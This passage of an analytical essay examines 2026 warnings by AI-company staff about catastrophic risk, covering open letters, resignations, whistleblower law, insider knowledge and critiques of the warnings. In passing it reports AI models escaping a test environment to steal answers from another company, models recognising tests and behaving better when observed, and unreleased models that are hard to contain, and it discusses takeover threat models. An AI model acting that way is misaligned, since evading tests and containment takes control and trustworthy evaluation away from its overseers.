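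The letter's signatories named extinction among the possible dangers of AI and said that companies held information about the risks but had little obligation to share it. They mainly argued that outsiders could not know how much they weren't being told. The letter contained little new evidence about AI itself.

### Staff organise in 2026

Employees kept resigning, and some told the public very little. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a letter by Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic and left early in 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He didn't say which actions he meant, so readers couldn't tell what had troubled him.

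In February, Google and OpenAI employees published a letter supporting Anthropic, a competitor that was refusing to let the American military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They wanted their own employers to refuse too. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google employees. The signatories were objecting to how a customer wanted to use AI, which is a separate concern from losing control of it.

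*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest statement by company staff, came out on July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and stole the test's answers from another AI company, Hugging Face. It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. It warned in particular about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

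The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that many of the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause later rather than a pause now. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so the tools would have to let each company check that its rivals had slowed down too.

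In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list, which has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from other companies. Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. Very few people at these companies had signed the 2023 pause letter. This time the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leike and Nanda also signed, and Nanda had earlier signed the Right to Warn letter.

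The list is strong evidence that concern about the pace of AI had spread well beyond a few dissidents. It can't show what share of staff agreed, because people chose whether to sign, and Google's 191 signatories are a tiny fraction of its workforce. Some signatories were recruiters or salespeople, with no special knowledge of the models. Signing also carried little risk for most people, and Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. Even so, 267 people on the first day's list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

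OpenAI responded that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI had used the words "at some point" in 2023 too, and it still gave no date. The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

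### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, signed the July letter. Six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic and announced it in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Accounts differ on the day he resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, says he posted on Monday (September 7). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, say he resigned on Tuesday and his colleagues replied the same night. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also gives Tuesday. Paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, places the posts on the evening of September 8, Pacific time, and TIME, which interviewed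 him, also gives September 8. The right date is Tuesday, September 8, and Monday looks like a mistake.

Most of the researchers who had left with public warnings worked on safety, but Coxon worked on pre-training, which gives a model most of its abilities. According to Gizmodo, he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o among other projects, and moved to Anthropic in 2026.

TIME asked him what he had seen. In the interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that AI progress was speeding up and was not under control. His main examples, AI's recent results in mathematics and the attack on Hugging Face, were public. An outsider could have drawn the same conclusions from news of these events.

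He did have some direct observations. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models knowing they were being tested had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This is a problem for safety work because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. He also said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press and expressed fear in private. He told TIME that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, but that many had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. He thought more people at OpenAI were there for the money or had not considered the stakes.

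Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He expected that it might, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". The Next Web notes that he considered the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure they were under, but never called it fake. He forecast that AI escaping human control was "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people acted. At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up the use of AI to build better AI.

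He gave up less than the headline "gave up his equity" suggests. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before any stock vests, so he left two months before he would have started to own shares. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, so he probably gave up a lot of money, though he gave no figure. As he said, he had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still held equity in OpenAI and would profit if it did well.

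### Two colleagues agree, and stay

Two people still at Anthropic backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

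Some reports were imprecise about the dates. Coxon had written that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or by about 2030. Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036, but paddo reported it as a 10% chance "this decade", a considerably more alarming claim.

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because each believes its rivals would be less responsible. They can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. If there is a plan, he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment that they can align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

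Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is the most useful part of this testimony. He would be among the first to know if there were a plan, and the company could easily have contradicted him by publishing one. The 10% is a personal estimate, like the survey answers AI Impacts collected. Marks's account of what senior staff believe is secondhand, but an anonymous survey inside the companies could test it.

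Neither man is known to have lost anything by speaking, and their chief executive soon expressed a similar view. Anthropic and OpenAI did not comment at first. By September 13, paddo had quoted Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and described a plan to keep building. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written two days before Coxon's resignation that racing towards self-improving AI was risky. Nolan reports that Pachocki favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company, but also argued that making future AI safe would require more powerful AI.

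### The autumn of 2026

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's job had shown him what the company tested and what it told the public, so he was well placed to judge. But "broken" is a general judgment, and a specific example of a skipped test or a softened result would be easier to check.

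On October 8, Yoshua Bengio published a blog post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon had urged lab researchers to "call for different conditions", which people can do without resigning. Marks said he stays because he hopes his research makes disaster less likely, which is the usual reason. If everyone who thinks as he does took Bengio's advice, the companies would lose people they can't easily replace, which might force them to change. Their leaving might also leave the most powerful models with the people who worry least, and fewer insiders who could tell the public what the companies are doing.

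The most serious report about unreleased models is *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24, 2026). According to the report, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether future models should stay inside the companies.

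OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Anthropic has a point about internal models, since the models that broke into other organisations that year did so during tests, and one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

If the report is accurate, these employees know something that outsiders can't, because nobody else has used the models. But Axios did not name the employees or say how many there were, and the public can't see the test results. An independent evaluator with access to the same models could confirm or correct the report.

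| Person | Saw or heard | Inferred | Forecast | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | His team ran short of computing power | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | OpenAI was not on course to be ready for smarter-than-human AI | His job; he soon had a similar one at Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Heard that Microsoft tested GPT-4 without the safety board's approval | OpenAI would not act responsibly | 70% chance of catastrophe | Risked about $1.7 million, which OpenAI then promised not to take |
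| Jacob Coxon | Models recognised tests; senior colleagues were afraid in private | AI was speeding up and not under control | Loss of control within a couple of years, by default | His job and unvested Anthropic stock; he kept his OpenAI equity |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence | It was not clearly on track to get one | More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | No known loss |
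| Samuel Marks | Senior staff were generally more worried | Money and rivalry keep companies building | Extinction possible in the next few years | No known loss |
| David Robinson | How OpenAI wrote its safety reports | Its culture was "broken" | No published estimate | His job |

### What the law now protects

No American law dealt specifically with warnings about AI when the Right to Warn signatories wrote their letter. California passed one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The act bars frontier model developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could in a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1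 billion of damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Hubinger would probably qualify, but Coxon, who trained models, probably would not. Covered employees are protected only when they report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. These provisions don't protect someone who posts a warning on X or talks to Axios. SB 53 therefore grants part of the first two requests in the Right to Warn letter and almost none of the fourth.

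The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and exchange messages with officials through an encrypted inbox. Under the act's timetable, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the act from August 2, 2026. It also covers contractors and former staff, and sometimes people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so an employee who thinks a legal training run is reckless may not be covered.

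A proposed US federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to regulators, to Congress or within their company, even if no one has broken a law. People who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

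## What can insiders know that outsiders cannot?

Whistleblower laws help the public only if employees have something to report that outsiders can't find out. Most of what Coxon said when he resigned was based on public events, while the Axios report in November described unreleased models that nobody outside two companies had used.

Some of what insiders know is private information that they could share in a few sentences if their employers let them. They also have tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and can't easily put into words.

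### Private knowledge

Staff at a frontier AI company use a model for weeks or months before anyone else does, and some models never leave the company. They see test results before the company decides which ones to publish. They also hear about near misses. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for more break-ins like those of 2026, and nobody outside the company could have done that search.

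Public and private accounts of the same fact can express different degrees of certainty even when neither is false. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but that the true one might plausibly exceed two. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was surer than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

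Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also made its own estimate, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

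METR, which saw the redacted material, wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to interpret it as a whole.

An outsider then challenged part of the result without seeing any of the data. METR had guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that a company whose researchers get more done has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He used a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Once he allowed for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration fell below 50%. METR could still be right, since his answer depends on how much computing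 power Anthropic actually added. But his objection was about how to interpret the data, and working at Anthropic gives nobody a special advantage in doing that.

### OpenAI's loss record

The clearest case of hidden information later becoming public came on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released 13 numbers recording how well the company's models predict text before post-training. The numbers measure prediction error, which engineers call pre-training loss or log-perplexity. OpenAI had used its formula to forecast the same kind of error for GPT-4.

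*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how a language model's loss is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Engineers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every word in a long text, and average the results. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

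OpenAI tested its models on code from its own files, which it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the scores: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Converted to probabilities, these scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next piece of code a 37% chance, and the third model gave it 47%. The improvement may seem modest for such a large difference in ability.

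Outsiders could try each released product, but they couldn't tell what came from pre-training and what came later until OpenAI shared its models' perplexity scores. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same, though almost three years separate them. On this measure, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training, apart from one larger model. Pre-training then started to improve quickly.

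METR's researchers could now work out how quickly OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores, with a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Lowering the loss by 0.1 would have taken OpenAI four and a half years at the old rate, but takes about eight months at the new one. OpenAI's researchers could have drawn the same lines months earlier, while people outside were still arguing about whether pretraining had stalled.

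Someone who followed the news closely could have expected an improvement, but not its size. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains the jump. It was common knowledge that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a spring 2026 model as two years of research producing results all at once. That is a good reason to doubt that the new rate will last. It is weaker evidence that outsiders already knew, because gw wrote after seeing METR's graph.

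Insiders had the loss figures but no reliable way to tell what they meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but that forecast could be wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set was small. Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

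The public waited so long to see these figures because they are commercially sensitive. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He published them because he thought it was more urgent for developers to agree on shared safety limits. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that labs rarely share such data. Outsiders therefore see this kind of evidence when a company decides that publishing it suits its purposes, and they cannot know what else the company is withholding.

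### Knowledge that people can't write down

Publishing every number would still leave out what people learn from practice. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The design had been published, but Collins found that nobody built a working laser from written instructions alone. The teams that succeeded had all spent time with people who already had a working laser, and even those people couldn't always say which detail mattered.

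Training a large model takes a good deal of judgment learned from experience. Someone who has watched many training runs gets a sense of which odd results will pass, which mean trouble, and when a model is giving an answer because it has recognised a test. Coxon's remark that models recognising tests was "just a daily fact" of the work sounds like this sort of knowledge. It deserves some weight even though he couldn't show it in a graph.

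Outsiders can gain tacit knowledge too, though. Once a company releases a model, millions of people use it and may notice things that a few hundred testers missed, as happened with GPT-3. Tacit knowledge also becomes outdated as new models replace the ones it came from, which matters for anyone who left a company a year or two ago.

Collins and Robert Evans later drew a distinction that helps to show who can judge a technical dispute. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work and add to it, while people with interactional expertise can't do the work but have spent so long among those who do that they can discuss it as well as an insider. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and a physicist each wrote answers to the same seven technical questions. Of nine specialists who compared the answers, seven couldn't tell which writer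 was the physicist, and two thought it was Collins.

A person doesn't have to train models to understand what those who train them are arguing about. A reporter who has covered the companies for ten years may understand it, as may a civil servant who works with their test results every day. But it takes long conversation with practitioners, and a senator won't learn enough from one hearing or a voter from a podcast.

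Contributory expertise is also narrow. Coxon had it in pre-training and Hubinger has it in alignment research, but neither makes a person an expert on how governments behave in an emergency. Listeners tend to miss this because someone who is plainly brilliant in one difficult field sounds convincing about others.

### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that it is an oversimplification to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most. He based the idea largely on his study of American nuclear missiles, published as *Inventing Accuracy* in 1990.

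He asked how anyone knew that a missile could hit a target thousands of miles away. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California to an atoll in the Pacific. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, a route that no test had covered. Engineers had to infer the accuracy of a wartime shot from test flights, measurements of the Earth's gravity and laboratory tests of components. They knew how much judgment went into the final figure, and they had doubts. Officials and officers who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figure tended to treat it as a fact. Doubt increased again among people far from the programme. Supporters of bombers, who competed for the same money, readily argued that the missiles might miss.

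If one plots uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts high, dips and rises again. The dip is the certainty trough.

O'Donovan and colleagues apply this to AI. They expect those closest to the technology to be less certain about it than people one stage removed, and conclude that assessments from people with political or financial stakes deserve scepticism. On this view, researchers who train and test models would express the most doubt about what the systems will do. Executives, investors and enthusiastic commentators, who rely on the researchers' results, would sound most certain that the technology works and that the companies can control it. Critics with no tie to the industry would distrust both claims.

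Hubinger, who works on alignment every day, said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Anthropic researchers who had seen the most data on the company's acceleration were unsure how to interpret it.

Other evidence doesn't fit the idea at all. The chief executives of three leading companies signed a statement about extinction, which the idea wouldn't predict of people in the trough. Marks reported that more senior employees were more worried. Coxon had trained models himself, yet he called loss of control "the default trajectory". Surveys of AI researchers haven't tested the idea either, since they don't separate out the staff who train frontier models.

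MacKenzie's engineers also doubted a number that their own tests had produced. An AI researcher who talks about extinction has no comparable test results to doubt. The pattern is therefore most useful for claims about whether a current model is safe or a safeguard works. On such questions, a confident executive should carry less weight than a hesitant engineer.

### Who is an expert on extinction?

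In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. For example, Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, then told the public that large doses of vitamin C would prevent colds and help treat cancer, but medical researchers found little evidence to support him.

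Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman in 2023, made a similar complaint two days after Coxon resigned. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against false rumours about his career and thought him well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. Hubinger's statement then supported Coxon's account of those beliefs. But Marcus saw less reason to think that people at these companies have "broad expertise about how the world works". He argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human being, and he had never seen anyone from Coxon's side do so with any sophistication. He added that people who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

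Coxon can report what his colleagues told him in private, and listeners should take that seriously. His statement that humanity may not survive is a prediction rather than a report from inside a laboratory.

Yudkowsky often answers demands for details with a comparison to chess. A weak player facing a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. The comparison shows that a forecast can be sound without a detailed story behind it. But people expect the grandmaster to win because they have watched thousands of games, and they have no such record of superintelligences competing with civilisations. The weaker chess player also can't call in help or switch off the opponent, as people might be able to do against an AI.

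A better reply to Marcus is that no discipline has a body of tested results on how machines might end humanity, so an AI researcher who discusses the question isn't ignoring the real experts. In Pauling's case, a doctor could tell him he was wrong about vitamin C because medicine had trials that could settle the point. Marcus, who trained as a cognitive scientist, also goes outside his field when he tells viewers not to worry, since that is a claim about war, politics and human survival.

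Still, some parts of the question fall within existing fields. Epidemiologists study how far a disease can spread, and military planners study what it takes to defeat a country. Ballantyne thinks questions like this, which need evidence from several fields, call for modesty and collaboration across those fields. An AI researcher who explains how an engineered virus would kill everyone is trespassing on another field unless they have consulted someone who knows about viruses.

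### A claim in five links

Five things have to happen for AI to cause human extinction through loss of control, and considering them separately makes it easier to see which experts are needed. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Link | Probability | Whose expertise bears on it | What a company insider can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives: someone builds an AI system powerful enough to be a threat | 0.8 | People who train and test models; forecasters | Unreleased models, loss records, the pace of research |
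| Alignment fails: the system pursues aims that people did not intend | 0.5 | Alignment researchers; independent evaluators | How models behave in tests, and whether the company has a plan |
| The system gains the means to do enormous harm | 0.5 | Specialists in computer security, biology and weapons | Results of hacking and biology tests; what access the company gives its models |
| Society fails to stop it | 0.5 | Political scientists, regulators, armed forces, emergency planners | Whether the company could shut a model down, and would |
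| Extinction follows | 0.5 | Epidemiologists; researchers on food supply, war and social collapse | Very little |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%. If an insider proved beyond doubt that the capability will arrive and that alignment will fail, those two probabilities would rise to 1 and the product to 12.5%. That is two and a half times the original figure and would alarm any government. But even with perfect knowledge of what goes on inside the companies, the chance that humanity survives would be seven in eight, because the other three probabilities depend mostly on the world outside.

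The effect is larger for a listener who starts out doubting that alignment will fail. Someone who gives failure a probability of only 0.1 begins with a total of 1%, and the same proof would raise that to 12.5%. Insider evidence therefore matters most to people who doubt the parts of the argument that insiders know about. It should have little effect on someone like Marcus, who mainly doubts that a hostile machine could kill everyone.

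The numbers also depend on what the warning is about. If it covers permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, the last link is no longer needed, and the same figures give 10%, or 25% with the insider's proof.

In a report he circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split a similar argument into six steps and also arrived at about 5%, for a catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

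The main objection to such calculations is that the links are not independent. A system clever enough to meet the capability condition would also be better at acquiring money or weapons and at evading anyone who tried to stop it. If alignment fails because a model has learned to behave well only when it recognises a test, the people who should stop it may not notice until late. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each one assumes that all the earlier links have already happened, but people often forget this and judge each link as if the system were an ordinary one. If, given the earlier links, there is a 0.8 chance that the system gains the means and a 0.8 chance that society fails to stop it, the total rises from 5% to nearly 13% without any new evidence from inside a company.

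Yudkowsky has warned of a related mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy: making an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a cautious probability. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. Silver's calculation didn't account for the fact that surviving one stage was evidence that Trump would survive the next.

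Dependence can also lower the total. If a badly aligned system did visible damage before it was powerful enough to win, people would have a reason to act, as they did on a small scale after the break-ins of 2026. People who study governments are better placed than AI researchers to judge whether governments would use such a warning well.

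## Do insiders have reasons to exaggerate the danger, or to play it down?

People who know more than the public may still have reasons to misreport what they know. Critics say the warnings advertise AI, draw attention away from harm it already does, and lead to rules that keep competitors out. Newspapers tend to combine these accusations, but a company could be guilty of one without the others.

### Warnings as advertising

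In 2023 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote about the one-sentence statement on extinction in Undark, an online science magazine. He asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and answered, in part, that "doomsaying is great marketing". He argued that people who believe a technology could end human existence will also believe that work on it is important and that any business or school without it will fall behind. He thought politicians might reason the same way and decide not to let China get there first.

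In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The media scholar Michael Serazio, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), connects it to the stock market. He argues that companies that want to be worth a trillion dollars need investors to think they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and that a machine capable of destroying civilisation could presumably also do routine office work. He considers the warnings of Coxon and Amodei part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

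Calo thinks most of the signatories are genuinely afraid, and Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Their claim is about the effect of the warnings, not the honesty of the people giving them. Sales or investment figures might confirm it, but these critics offer none. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, one might expect to see it there too. It is more plausible that the warnings attract investors, who are a different audience.

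### Warnings as a distraction

Calo's other explanation was that companies find it cheaper to discuss a hypothetical threat than to deal with present ones, such as false statements, bias, surveillance, lost jobs and AI's energy use. Fixing these takes staff and money, and shareholders dislike the expense. He also argued that public attention and funds are finite.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) gives a newer list of dangers, including fraud, sexual images of children and deepfakes in elections. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks talk of extinction may create a "smokescreen" for these dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

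The evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms is weak. Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried no less about these harms after reading headlines about catastrophe. Writers can also address both subjects together. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published eight days before Seymour's article in the same magazine, treats existential risk as real and argues that managing it means taking on the industry's concentrated power.

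Calo also predicted that action against extinction risk would consist of vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories. California's SB 53 and the British government's testing institute already go further, though Calo could fairly answer that neither has burdened the companies much.

Ball argues more convincingly that a story about a rogue machine makes the company's carelessness easier to overlook. When OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, many reports said they had "gone rogue". Ball cites Melanie Mitchell's less dramatic account, in which engineers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the models a route to the internet. Insiders can avoid obscuring the company's responsibility by reporting both that the models did something nobody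 wanted and that the company's carelessness allowed it.

### Warnings as a route to favourable rules

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Andrew Ng's complaint on behalf of open-source developers is a charge of regulatory capture. In October 2023 Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting it.

By 2026, writers at opposite ends of American politics were making the same complaint. Matthew Petti argues in the libertarian magazine Reason that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands (*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe*, 2026). On the left, Timothy Noah wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026).

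Capture could work through the cost of compliance. If a licence required $10 million worth of safety tests, a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice, while a university or a start-up might have to give up. Altman asked senators for licensing in May 2023, but Calo points out that Altman also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if its rules became too burdensome. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that posed little threat to small competitors because it was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI may like regulation in general but resist it whenever it would bind the company, or it may have sincerely thought those rules were bad.

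Sincere and self-interested warnings can support the same law. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers enjoyed a day without legal competition. The bootleggers' profits are a good reason to read the law carefully, but they don't show that alcohol is harmless.

Some people who take extinction seriously agree that their side has neglected regulatory capture. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented in an online discussion of *AI regulation is unsafe* that supporters of such regulation hadn't thought very much about how capture might make it harder to reduce the risk. The accusation of capture therefore counts mainly against the policies that companies propose. A senator who suspects Altman's motives has grounds to reject the licensing he proposes, but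 needs other evidence to judge whether his forecast is wrong.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all three accusations "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He isn't neutral, since he helped Daniel Kokotajlo write the *AI 2027* scenario, but he gives three reasons that anyone can check.

His opening argument is that experts without ties to big companies are just as concerned. He cites the AI Impacts survey that researchers answered in 2024, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar loss of control, and names Hinton and Bengio. He writes that neither man "was affiliated with a major AI company", a few lines after reporting that Hinton quit Google, where Hinton had worked for ten years. He also writes that Bengio said he "regretted his life's work". That closely matches what the New York Times reported about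 Hinton, and Bengio has disowned a similar headline.

The argument still holds after those corrections. Hinton began his public warnings as he left Google, Bengio has spent his career at a university, and most of the people surveyed have no AI company's share price to protect. The companies can't have invented a fear that so many people outside them share, though the outsiders may have picked it up from insiders or from the same books.

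Alexander next argues that Dario Amodei's concern about AI risk predates Anthropic. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped rival organisations could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, whose account Alexander takes from the New Yorker, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's 2026 proposal for a coordinated slowdown resembles the plan that Hedley, his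 adviser, suggested nine years earlier.

Altman's record is also some evidence against the charge that AI leaders' warnings are marketing. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Yudkowsky point out that Altman made his "greatest threat" remark in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Senator Blumenthal later read the remark back to him. If Altman had wanted to advertise his product by calling it deadly, a Senate hearing would have been an excellent place to do it, but he instead listed concerns such as privacy, children's safety and disinformation.

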